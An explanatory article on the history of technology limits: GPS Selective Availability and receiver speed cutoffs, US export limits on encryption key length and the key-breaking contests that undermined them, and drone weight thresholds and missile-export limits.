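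President Clinton said that the Secretary of Defense had recommended ending SA and that threat assessments supported the decision, according to Geography Realm's *U.S. discontinues selective availability of GPS to public*. The government gave civilian demand as a main reason. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, an official list from the time, says that a basic car navigation system could be off by one or two blocks, and that SA made it hard to tell which of two parallel highways a car was on. It put the world market for GPS at more than $8 billion. But commercial users had been asking for a better signal since at least the mid-1990s, so their demand does not explain why the Pentagon agreed when it did.

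The government also hoped to discourage rivals. The 1995 study warned that SA "sustains foreign doubts" about America's commitment to GPS as a global service, according to Lopez, a journalist who covered its release. On 2 May 2000 the head of NASA flew to a conference in Edinburgh to announce the change in person. Europe was then close to investing heavily in Galileo, its own navigation system. *Deselecting Unavailability*, an attendee's account in Inside GNSS, treats the timing as deliberate.

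Europe built Galileo anyway. Weeden attributes this to a desire for independence and a stronger European space industry, and finds that American attempts to dissuade the Europeans only hardened their support. A more accurate GPS signal could not remove concern about US military control, especially while the satellites could still degrade the signal.

Competition from existing satellites was weaker in 2000 than in 1995 because GLONASS had fallen into disrepair. The limit became ineffective because 34 countries were by then broadcasting corrections to the American signal from their own radio beacons. The Pentagon agreed to end the degradation, probably mainly because of its progress with regional jamming. The government's *GPS SA Factsheet* says newly demonstrated technology let the United States degrade GPS in one region instead of worldwide.

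The government did not resume degrading the signal during the two wars that followed. Officials publicly reaffirmed the availability of civilian GPS after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again at the start of the Iraq war in March 2003. According to *Selective Availability*, the government's page on the subject, in September 2007 they decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to degrade the civilian signal. Until then, a future president could have ordered the error restored, but such an order would have no effect on GPS III satellites.

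### Jamming as a substitute

SA could only be applied worldwide. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), another official page, cites this limit to assure users abroad that the government had not left SA on in their countries. A jammer, by contrast, drowns out the signal in the surrounding area by transmitting noise on a satellite's frequency.

The National Research Council proposed that American forces jam the GPS frequency that carried the civilian code and navigate with the encrypted military code on the other frequency. An enemy would lose DGPS as well, since its corrections are useless without the civilian signal. Against a capable opponent, jamming would be much more effective than SA, which still let receivers determine their position to within 100 m.

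Under the plan, a jammer could also stop American receivers from starting up, because military receivers of the time usually locked on to the civilian code before they could find the military one. The committee wanted receivers that could find the military code directly. It thought the technology was available and that troops could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

Galileo then posed another threat to the scheme, because the European Union planned to put its protected government signal on the same frequencies as M-code, a new American military signal. The United States could not then have jammed the European signal without jamming its own. In December 2001 the Deputy Secretary of Defense wrote to several European defence ministers to ask for a change, but the ministers did not control the programme. A 2004 agreement moved the European signal so that it no longer directly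 overlapped M-code, and committed both sides to compatible civilian signals.

Weeden points out that this arrangement lets anyone jam different countries' civilian signals all at once without harming their own forces, because those signals now sit close together and apart from the military ones. American officials in the 1990s had assumed that only the United States would be able to do this effectively. By 2024, according to a report by the aviation group OpsGroup that Weeden cites, false GPS signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly in the Middle East, around the Black Sea and near Russia. OpsGroup attributes them mainly to side effects of nearby wars.

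US export controls restricted sales of receivers with well-known defences against jamming, which made it harder for civilians to protect themselves. A State Department rule in the Federal Register (2025) has since relaxed some of these controls by taking anti-jamming systems and certain antennas for satellite navigation off the munitions list. These items now come under the Commerce Department's less restrictive export rules. GPS World's *CRPAs for PNT removed from ITAR list* reports the State Department's reasoning that some of these antennas "no longer provide a critical military advantage".

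### Speed and altitude limits inside receivers

Selective Availability (SA) limited how accurate a GPS position could be. Export rules also led manufacturers to make receivers stop reporting their position above certain speeds and altitudes, to keep commercial receivers out of missiles.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of states that coordinate their export controls on missiles and large drones. Its 1996 list covered receivers able to navigate at speeds above 515 m/s (1,000 knots) and at altitudes above 18 km. An airliner cruises at about half that speed and well below that altitude, while a ballistic missile with a range of 300 km needs to reach roughly 1,700 m/s. The two limits therefore hardly affect ordinary users, whereas Selective Availability made every civilian position less accurate.

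Manufacturers interpreted the "and" between the two limits differently. Make's *GPS Units Disable Themselves If They Go Faster Than 1,200 MPH* describes how some made their receivers stop only when both limits were exceeded, while others made them stop at either one. A manual from the American manufacturer Trimble gives the stricter version, in which the receiver cuts out above 1,000 knots or above 18,000 m. The difference matters for weather balloons, which drift slowly but can rise above 30 km. A receiver that stops only when both limits are exceeded will work for the whole flight, while one that stops at either will fail partway up. The stricter reading was safer for manufacturers, since an export violation could cost them far more than losing a few balloon customers.

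The same GPS receiver could have different limits in the United States and abroad. *Export laws don't just affect crypto* (Adams, 1996), a message to an internet mailing list, quotes the small print of a specification sheet that offered American customers versions that worked at up to 25,000 knots, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit. The limit was a setting that the manufacturer chose for each market, and a government able to build a long-range missile could probably build a receiver without it.

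The current US rule is narrower in some ways. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, a presentation by a Commerce Department official (Kim, 2022), gives a speed threshold of 600 m/s, with no altitude test, for receivers designed or modified for use in the air. Any receiver designed or modified for missiles needs a licence whatever its top speed, which matters because most cruise missiles fly slower than 600 m/s. Ordinary commercial receivers fall under a much less restrictive entry on the control list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018). The MTCR's (2024) international list still included satellite navigation receivers nearly 25 years after SA ended.

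## Why did the US give up its key-length limits on exported encryption?

Until January 2000, the US government limited the key length of most encryption products that American companies sold abroad. The general limit was 40 bits for much of the 1990s and 56 bits at the end. It was meant to help the National Security Agency (NSA) read the foreign communications it intercepted. The government gave up the limits because businesses on the internet needed strong encryption, foreign customers could already get it elsewhere, and Congress was moving towards lifting the limits itself. By then, volunteers with ordinary computers had broken keys of both lengths.

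### How many keys there are to try

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of zeros and ones. An eavesdropper can try possible keys one after another until readable text appears, which is called brute-force search. If the cipher (the scrambling method) is well designed, no other method is much faster, so the time needed to break the encryption depends on the length of the key.

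Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion (2^40) 40-bit keys and about 72,000 trillion (2^56) 56-bit keys, which is 65,536 (2^16) times as many. An eavesdropper who tries keys one by one finds the right one, on average, after trying about half of them.

A longer key adds almost no burden for the user, which made it hard to settle on a compromise length. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that experts told customers there was no point in encryption much stronger than the rest of a security system, but customers wanted 128-bit keys anyway because they seemed no more expensive than short ones.

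A key of a given length also offers less protection over time. Each time the eavesdropper's computers double in speed, a key loses the equivalent of one bit. A student may be able to break a key that only an intelligence agency could break a few years earlier.

### From munition to 40 bits

For most of the Cold War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armies, and the United States classed it as a munition. The NSA took an interest in civilian encryption from the start. *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001), a legal history written for Congress, recounts that IBM completed a cipher with a 128-bit key in 1971. After discussions with the NSA, the company reportedly cut the key to 56 bits. The government adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and businesses used for decades.

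Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. Altman and McGlone point out in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that export controls were therefore the NSA's only effective way to limit the encryption people used abroad. The State Department issued the licences but relied almost entirely on the NSA's advice. Exporters had to name the final customer and then wait weeks or months for an answer, a process poorly suited to software sold through dealers. The munitions rules also applied even when comparable products were available abroad. Products with a narrow purpose, such as cash machines, fell under the Commerce Department's less strict rules.

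In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached an understanding with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Officials would quickly approve products for export if they used either of two RSA ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau doubt that the 40-bit limit satisfied either side. A personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month, and companies need to keep product plans and staff records secret for much longer.

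### What the limits gave the intelligence agencies

Even 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could break in a month, hindered the NSA's monitoring. The agency monitored huge numbers of messages and had a fraction of a second to decide whether its equipment should record each one. Computers a thousand times faster than a personal computer would still have needed about three quarters of an hour to break each key.

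When few people used encryption, encrypting a message marked it as interesting. If many people had used it, the agency could not have told which encrypted messages mattered, and storing them all would have filled its disks. Diffie and Landau therefore think that even 40-bit encryption would have been a formidable barrier if it had protected a few percent of the world's traffic.

On this account, the controls helped the NSA most by discouraging companies from building encryption into their products at all. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to develop two versions of a product. Security features also work best when engineers design them in from the beginning. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption, or none, to their American customers too.

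Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, but they judge that the policy prevented the widespread use of encryption for forty of its fifty years. The policy worked for so long partly because few civilians needed encryption before their computers began to exchange sensitive information over networks.

Opponents of the limits objected that strong encryption products were already available abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration's supporters agreed but said that few people used those products. This was a reasonable reply, because most people keep whatever encryption comes with their software, so a limit on the leading American programs could still leave most traffic readable. The argument weakened as encryption became a standard part of web browsers and online shops.

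### Key recovery

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to let people have stronger encryption without shutting out the police and the NSA. Its Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used 80-bit keys, and two federal agencies would each hold part of a spare key. Officials with legal authority could combine the parts and listen in, but few customers wanted the chip.

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy. The council's committee concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Many critics had expected the committee to side with the administration, because former officials made up much of the membership and 13 of the 16 members received security clearances. The committee recommended making DES products easy to export and gradually relaxing the other controls. It also advised the government to experiment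 with spare-key systems but not to promote them aggressively, since nobody had shown that they worked on a large scale.

The administration loosened the limit that autumn but tied the change to spare keys, which it now called key recovery. In November President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) cites the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market. The new terms appear in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996):

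- A company could export products with keys of any length if officials with legal authority could recover the messages without the user's knowledge.
- It could export 56-bit products without key recovery until the end of 1998 if it submitted an acceptable plan to develop or market products that had it. It had to renew this permission every six months by showing that it was keeping to the plan.
- Ordinary mass-market software with 40-bit keys needed only a quick one-time review.

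The move to the Commerce Department would normally have let exporters cite foreign availability, but Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, ruled this out. The order states that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not debate the matter publicly without touching on classified information. The National Research Council's committee had concluded that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without such information.

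Most computer companies rejected the key-recovery condition, according to *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*, a January 1997 news report in The Independent. They feared that foreign customers would not buy a product whose keys the US government could obtain. Companies that did apply faced delays, which FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, written by exporters' lawyers, largely blames on the FBI. It reports that some requests had waited four times the official 15 days.

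### The code-breaking contests

While officials negotiated over limits of 40 and 56 bits, programmers set out to show how little protection such keys gave. In July 1995 one of them posted a record of a session encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser and challenged others to decrypt it. Two groups found the 40-bit key within about five weeks. RSA Data Security, which wanted to sell stronger products abroad, later offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths. The key-breaking times below come mainly from *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, a survey by Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist.

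| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time | Share of keys tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | Just over half |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Computers of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours | About 32% |
| Spring 1997 | 56 bits | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days | 52% |
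| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers' computers, linked over the internet | 39 days | 88% |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours | 25% |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours | 22% |

Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, ran the 3.5-hour search on idle workstations at the University of California, Berkeley. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) gives a speed of 100 billion keys an hour, so the search covered only about a third of the 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so the same machines would have needed about 26 years to find one with the same luck, and 82 years to try them all.

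Eighteen months later, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. According to EFF, the machine took less than a year to build, cost less than $250,000 and tried 88 billion keys a second. That was about 3,200 times as fast as Goldberg's 250 workstations. Luck also shortened this search somewhat, but the machine could have tried every possible key in a little over nine days.

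The DES-cracking machine was so fast because its chips did only one job. Rambus' *DES Key Search* describes more than 37,000 search units that tested DES keys and passed the promising ones to an ordinary PC for a second check. Each unit tried about 2.5 million keys a second, while each of Goldberg's workstations tried about 110,000 with a different cipher. An estimate based on general-purpose computers had therefore made 56-bit keys look much safer than they were.

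Specialists knew this long before EFF built its machine. In 1977 Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener designed one for $1 million that would need 3.5 hours per key. Clayton notes that EFF's machine was the first anyone acknowledged building, and that experts believed major governments had been running their own for years.

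The limits were meant to keep exported encryption weak enough for the NSA to break, and these contests showed that criminals and business rivals could break it too. A foreign bank that bought a 40-bit American product in 1997 was exposed to anyone with access to a university computer room.

### Ways round the limits

Foreign customers could buy strong encryption from companies that US law did not reach. A 1997 survey by the company Trusted Information Systems found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 800 products from 35 countries, and at least 167 of those products had strong encryption. These totals don't measure how many people used the products. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Grimmett summarises, found that the controls had reduced American companies' market share in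 14 countries but had made little or no difference in seven others.

Some American companies made a strong version of their products for customers at home and a weak one for export. Netscape, for instance, sold a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit one abroad. This was legal, but it added costs and signaled to foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product. The joint study found that some smaller security companies could not afford to make two versions.

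Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, reached an unusual agreement with the US government in 1996 for the international edition of Notes, its email and office program. The program used 64-bit keys but sent 24 bits of each key along with the message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search only 2^40 keys, while any other eavesdropper had to search 2^64, about 17 million times as many. This gave foreign customers much better protection against criminals but almost no protection against the US government.

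Exporters who accepted key recovery could also limit what they handed over. One company in FindLaw's account encrypted each message twice. If officials made a lawful request, the company removed the strong outer layer itself without giving up the key, and the government then had to break the 40-bit inner layer.

Controls designed for packaged products worked worst on published source code, the human-readable form of a program. Around the time of the 1992 understanding, Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, but prosecutors dropped the case without charges.

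MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and have a working program. The government did not challenge the publication, and its 1996 rules exempted printed source code while still controlling the same code on a disk or a website. Officials reserved the right to extend the controls to scannable printed code, but banning a book would have been hard to defend under the First Amendment.

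Open-source software made the problem worse for officials. Programmers around the world publish their code for anyone to use and change, much as some AI developers now publish their models. An American could release an operating system without encryption, and programmers elsewhere could easily add it. Diffie and Landau consider open source a major reason the government gave up the limits, because it left no single manufacturer for officials to regulate.

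### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the source code of his own encryption method online without a licence. The government replied that it controlled code for what it could do on a computer, not for any ideas it expressed. Bernstein argued that programmers also use source code to explain ideas to each other.

In 1996 a federal district court in California ruled in Bernstein's case that source code was protected speech. It then held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because it required official permission before publication. Bernstein won again in 1997, after the Commerce Department took over the controls, and an appeals court upheld that ruling by two votes to one in May 1999.

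Bernstein's victory set no lasting precedent. In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post the code. Other federal courts had disagreed on the question, depending on whether they saw code mainly as expression or as a device. The case made the controls legally risky to keep, but no final judgment forced the government to abandon them.

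### The retreat of 1998 to 2000

In September 1998, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without any key-recovery plan. Two months earlier, a machine built by EFF, a small non-profit, had broken DES, showing that keys of that length could be broken in days. The rule in the Federal Register (1998) took effect on 31 December and still required a one-time technical review. It also allowed keys of any length for certain users, such as the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and, in approved countries, insurers, health organisations and online merchants.

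The administration was also trying to get other countries to adopt limits. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that coordinates export-control lists, agreed to exempt mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. This moved several countries towards stricter controls, because the earlier lists had not restricted mass-market encryption software. But each member decided how to apply the agreement.

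European governments soon had less reason to cooperate. A 1999 report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite communications. Many Europeans concluded that its purpose was industrial espionage, which gave them good reason to want encryption that the NSA could not break.

By the summer of 1999, a bill to free most encryption exports had passed through five House committees. Its passage into law was far from certain, since the armed services and intelligence committees had approved much more restrictive versions and the president had threatened to veto earlier bills. On 16 September the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself. Making them by regulation let it keep the power to tighten the rules again without asking Congress.

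The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) ended most of the limits on 14 January. After a technical review, companies could export products with keys of any length to any non-government user, except in the seven countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could publish open-source code if they told the bureau where to find it.

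Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and the rules did not treat equipment for protecting large communications networks as retail. According to Diffie and Landau, national communication systems were the NSA's main target. The agency therefore kept some control over the sales that mattered most to it, which probably made it easier to give up control over the others.

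Diffie and Landau also point to a change in the government's arguments. During the 1990s officials increasingly cited terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles to justify the controls, and designed their proposals around police work with court orders. The intelligence agencies wanted to monitor foreign traffic broadly and secretly, so they gained little from these proposals and supported them less. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would have strong encryption only if its makers could also sell it abroad.

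Growing opposition from American companies helps explain the timing, which foreign availability alone does not. Hundreds of foreign products were already on sale by 1997, and the president had expressly told officials that they could disregard such competition. By 1999, the internet had given many more American companies a reason to oppose the limits, and the companies had supporters in Congress.

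In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption export controls among its members and with close partners. The United States adopted similar terms for the same countries the following month. The looser policy remained in place after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but found no support in the Bush administration or among other members of Congress and dropped the idea.

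### What remains of the limits

Key lengths still appear in US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* lists three thresholds above which a product falls under the main encryption entry on the control list:

- 56 bits for symmetric ciphers such as DES, in which both sides use the same key.
- 512 bits for RSA and similar public-key methods, in which one key is public and the other secret. These need longer keys because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors, instead of trying every key.
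- 112 bits for public-key methods based on elliptic curves, for which attackers have fewer shortcuts.

Almost every modern product exceeds these figures, and companies can export most of them without a licence. Exceeding the old limit now triggers review and reporting requirements, which the government has gradually reduced. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) reports that many mass-market components no longer need a review before export. Programmers who publish source code that uses only standard encryption no longer have to notify the government first.

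The old limits also left a weakness in software that long outlasted the policy. In the 1990s, web browsers and servers had to support weak "export-grade" encryption so that American and foreign versions could communicate. Many programs still supported it in 2015, when researchers disclosed two flaws called FREAK and Logjam. An attacker on the same network could alter the first messages between a browser and a website to make them use export-grade keys, even if both supported strong encryption.

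FREAK exploited 512-bit RSA keys, and Logjam exploited 512-bit keys for Diffie-Hellman, another public-key method. Researchers first broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, which took 292 computers, a Cray supercomputer and more than five months. By 2015 an attacker could break one within hours on rented computers. The flaws affected people in the United States as well as abroad, and software makers had to disable export-grade modes that exporters had not needed for fifteen years.

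## How well have weight, speed and range limits on drones held?

Weight limits on civil drones have lasted, and some have become stricter. In 2015 the United States began requiring owners to register drones heavier than 250 g. That figure came from a hasty calculation, but the US has kept it and many other countries have copied it. Japan and the United Kingdom have since lowered theirs to 100 g. The main limit on exports of military drones, set in 1987, has weakened. It covers drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The international guidelines still contain those figures, but since September 2025 the US government has reviewed exports of American drones as if they were fighter aircraft, which the guidelines do not cover.

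### How a task force arrived at 250 grams

In October 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, asked a task force of 25 organisations which drones should require registration. The members included pilots' associations, retailers such as Walmart, and drone makers, including China's DJI, the largest in the world. The task force had less than a month to answer and met for three days.

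The members considered limits based on speed, altitude, cameras and the ability to fly out of the operator's sight. They chose weight because owners would find it easy to understand and apply. They looked only at the danger to people on the ground, since nobody had good data on what happens when a drone hits an aircraft.

The FAA's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) calculates how heavy a falling drone must be to carry 80 joules, roughly the energy of a 1 kg weight after an 8 m fall. The task force took from earlier studies the estimate that an object with this energy has a 30% chance of killing someone it hits on the head.

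A falling drone speeds up until air resistance equals its weight, and from then on it falls at a constant speed, its terminal velocity. The square of that speed is

v² = 2mg / (ρSC)

where m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³). S is the area the drone presents to the air, which the task force set at 0.02 m², the size of a 10 by 20 cm rectangle. C is the drag coefficient, a measure of how much an object's shape resists the air, and the task force assumed 0.3. A 250 g drone then falls at about 25 m/s, or 90 km/h. Its energy is half its mass times the square of its speed: ½ × 0.25 × 25² = 78 joules, close to the 80 joules the members were looking for.

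On these assumptions, the impact energy grows with the square of the weight, because a heavier drone of the same size also falls faster. A 500 g drone would hit with about four times the energy of a 250 g drone.

The task force then estimated how often a 250 g drone would kill someone, using these values:

| Factor | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Failures | 1 per 100 flight hours |
| Area of the drone | 0.02 m² |
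| People on the ground | 10,000 per square mile, or 0.0039 per m² |
| Share of them outdoors and exposed | 20% |
| Chance that a hit kills | 30% |

Multiplying them gives 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 4.7 × 10^-8 deaths per flight hour, or less than one death in 20 million hours. The task force judged this risk reasonable after comparing it with the risks of crewed aviation. It is about 50 times the acceptable risk for commercial air transport (about 10^-9) and about a thousandth of the actual risk for general aviation, which is mostly private flying (about 5 × 10^-5).

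This second calculation had little effect on the 250 g figure. A drone's weight affects the calculated risk mainly by changing the chance that a hit is fatal, and even if every hit were fatal, the risk would still be about 300 times lower than in general aviation. The figure therefore depended almost entirely on the choice of 80 joules and on the assumed size and shape of the drone.

Several members were uneasy about the weight limit for registration. Some thought it would make the programme look silly by requiring people to register toys, while others wanted no exemption at all. Some pointed to 25 years of records showing that birds weighing around four pounds (1.8 kg) very rarely cause fatal air accidents. All agreed that the limit was for registration only, and that the FAA should not base operating restrictions on it unless safety required that.

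The 250 g figure spread anyway. Within five months, a second FAA committee had used it as the upper limit of its lowest-risk category for flights over people. The committee defined the next category by the chance of serious injury, which had to be 1% or less (*Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released*, 2016). By the end of 2016, proposals in Canada, Russia and the European Union had also included the 250 g line.

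### DJI's case against the figure

Stockwell and Schulman (2016), in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*, argued that the limit for the lowest-risk drones should be about 2.2 kg, almost nine times the 250 g threshold. Both worked for DJI, a drone maker with an obvious interest in a higher limit. They reported that most small drones weighed 2.5 kg or less, so a 2.2 kg limit could have freed much of the market from regulation. *How 1960s Nuclear-Fallout Math Influences Today's Drone Regulations* (2017), a notice carried by the Pentagon information centre DSIAC, calls the paper thorough but self-serving.

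Their most damaging finding is that the curve linking energy to the chance of death goes back to a 1968 study of how many Americans a nuclear war would kill, and that none of the later reports had tested it. The task force took the curve from a 2012 report by MITRE, an American research organisation. MITRE had copied it from a British paper on debris from explosions, which relied on American reports on explosives safety and missile ranges, and those led back to the 1968 study.

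The 1968 researchers were interested in flying glass and concrete. Their impact data came from objects weighing less than 10 g, and they extrapolated to objects of up to 50 kg. They also assumed that the war would destroy the health system, so they counted 10% of superficial wounds as fatal. They were reassured that their curve roughly agreed with the older 80-joule rule of thumb.

Stockwell and Schulman also disputed the assumptions about the falling drone. A drag coefficient of 0.3 is about that of a sports car, whereas a drone with four propellers on arms is anything but streamlined. They changed the assumptions one after another:

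| Assumptions | Resulting weight limit |
|---|---|
| Those of the task force | 250 g |
| Drag coefficient of 1 | 450 g |
| Also an area of 0.03 m² | 550 g |
| Also only a third of the energy reaches the person | 1.1 kg |
| Also a threshold of 200 joules and a larger drone | 2.2 kg |

The first two changes are well founded, because a quadcopter is clearly shaped differently from a sports car. The third rests on what the paper calls preliminary research. It also seems to require a larger drone, because the formula gives about 950 g if the area stays at 0.03 m².

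The last change relies on records of police firing bean bags and plastic rounds, which carry 160 to 250 joules. According to the curve, these should kill 80 to 95% of the people they hit, but a Justice Department study found 8 deaths among 782 injuries, about 1%. This is strong evidence against using the curve for blows in general. However, police usually aim away from the head, and the task force's 30% applied to blows to the head, where a falling drone may well land. The paper's case for a limit of around 500 g is good, but its case for 2.2 kg is weaker.

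Stockwell and Schulman also showed that the risk calculation can't settle much, because its result depends so heavily on the values chosen. With optimistic but plausible values for every factor, it gives 10^-13 deaths per flight hour, which they compare to an experienced pilot flying in an empty park. With pessimistic values it gives 10^-2, for a novice flying a larger drone over a crowded beach. Where and how well people fly affects the risk far more than a few hundred grams of weight does.

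### Drones built to weigh 249 grams

Regulators did not raise the limit, so DJI built drones to fit under it. The first Mavic Mini, in 2019, weighed 249 g. Japan regulated drones from 200 g at the time, so DJI sold a 199 g version there with a smaller battery. In June 2022 Japan lowered its threshold to 100 g, which brought the 199 g version under the rules as well.

DJI says it took the 250 g threshold as a challenge, and that each Mini that replaced a heavier drone made flying safer. The claim is self-interested but basically right, because a lighter drone can't hit someone with as much force, which is what the regulators wanted. By contrast, companies that sold 40-bit encryption abroad met the export limit by making their products worse for customers.

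Weight is a much poorer guide to a drone's other capabilities. DJI's Mini 5 Pro, introduced in 2025, has a large camera sensor, obstacle detection in all directions and a flight time of 36 minutes. A light drone this capable can invade privacy or stray near an airport as easily as a heavier one. That may be partly why Japan and the UK lowered their thresholds while the technology improved. The UK's registration threshold fell from 250 g to 100 g on 1 January 2026, according to DroneXL's *DJI Mini 5 Pro's 250-Gram Problem*.

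In the EU, drones under 250 g face lighter operating rules, but the owner must still register as a drone operator if the drone has a camera and is not legally a toy. EASA's *I bought a DJI Mini (weight 249g) how can I operate it?* (2022), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, says that the owner of a 249 g DJI Mini must register for this reason, but the pilot needs no training certificate.

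The Mini 5 Pro also showed how awkward an exact threshold can be. DJI's specifications give its weight as 249.9 g, plus or minus 4 g, but owners who weighed theirs mostly found 252 or 253 g. The engineers had been saving fractions of a gram with aluminium screws and foil tape. An industry source told DroneXL that new propellers and a better speaker for sounds such as the start-up jingle, both late changes, had added about 2 g each.

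EASA accepted a 3% manufacturing tolerance, which allows up to 257.5 g, and kept the Mini 5 Pro in the lightest class. The UK allows no tolerance, and Canada told pilots to check the weight themselves. US law sets the limit at 0.55 pounds, which DroneXL converts to 249.5 g, so even a Mini 5 Pro at its advertised weight is slightly too heavy for the exemption.

Three extra grams raise the energy of a fall by about 2%, which makes almost no difference to safety. Any exact limit rules out some drones that are barely more dangerous than those it allows, and a tolerance only moves the cutoff a few grams higher. The advantage of a weight limit is that owners can check whether a drone complies in a minute with a kitchen scale.

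### Height, speed and the EU classes

The standard US rules for small drones, which all commercial operators must follow, apply to drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). They limit height to 400 feet (122 m) above the ground and speed to 100 mph (161 km/h). These limits are ceilings that operators need special permission to exceed, whereas the 250 g threshold triggers additional requirements.

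The EU generally limits drones to 120 m above the ground. It also sorts new models into classes that determine how close to people a pilot may fly.

| Class | Maximum weight | Distance from people not involved in the flight |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | May fly over individuals but not crowds |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules on impact | Should not deliberately fly over them |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | 30 m, or 5 m in a low-speed mode |
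| C3 and C4 | Under 25 kg | Away from people and 150 m from built-up areas |

A drone can qualify for the second class either by weighing less than 900 g, a proxy for the harm it could do, or by transferring less than 80 joules to a person's head when it falls, a closer measure of that harm. A company with a soft or slow-falling design can pay for tests instead of cutting weight. European law keeps the old 80-joule figure but applies it to the energy actually transferred, which answers one of DJI's complaints about the American calculation.

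These limits differ in who has to comply. The manufacturer makes sure that a model fits its EU class, but only the pilot can keep a particular flight under a height limit, unless the manufacturer has built the limit into the drone.

For years DJI built some restrictions into its drones. When the task force reported in 2015, the company was introducing software to keep them out of sensitive areas, and AVweb's *FAA Drone Recommendations Released* says this software might make registration less important. US law never required the restrictions, which depended on the policy of one foreign company, though many people took them for part of the rules. In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks for American users with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

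The remaining safeguards mostly help police find the operator afterwards. In the US, a drone that needs registration must also have Remote ID, which broadcasts its identity and position by radio. This helps only if the owner has registered and left the broadcast on.

Compliance is hard to judge from the early figures. More than 600,000 Americans registered in the first year, and the FAA estimated that each owned three drones, or about 1.8 million in total. Stockwell and Schulman put the number of drones in the country at 3 million or more. The rest were either light enough to be exempt or flying illegally, and nobody knew how many were in each group.

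In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration rule for hobbyists, because Congress had earlier barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the rule that December. Registration was cheap and quick, and it gave foreign competitors no advantage, so companies had little reason to fight it as they had fought the limits on encryption.

### The 300 km and 500 kg limit on military drones

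The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which also led to the speed and altitude limits in GPS receivers, restricts exports of large drones. Its 35 member states place a missile or drone in Category I if it can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and they apply a "strong presumption" against exporting it, whatever the buyer wants it for. Drones that can fly that far but can't carry 500 kg are in Category II, where governments have more freedom to approve a sale.

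The founders chose the 500 kg payload and 300 km range limits with nuclear missiles in mind. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) cites a Canadian government statement that they chose 500 kg because a country's first nuclear weapons would probably be crude and heavy. The 300 km matched the distances in most regions where a country might use a nuclear missile, and exporting countries found it workable. Because chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter, the partners in 1993 extended the presumption against export to missiles of any size if they judged that the buyer intended to use them for weapons of mass destruction.

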